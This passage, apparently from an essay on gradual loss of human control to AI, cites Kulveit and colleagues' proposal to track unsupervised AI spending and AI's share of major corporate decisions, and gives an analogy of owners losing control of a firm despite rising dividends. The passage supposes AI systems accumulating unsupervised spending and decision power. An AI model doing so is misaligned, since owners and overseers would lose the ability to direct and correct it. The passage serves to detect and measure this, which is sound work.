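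Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring drift across the economy, for instance by tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. A single firm could keep the same records. If the manager's unsupervised spending rose from 5% of the firm's cash to 60% over a decade, the owners would know their control was weakening, even if their dividends had gone up every year.
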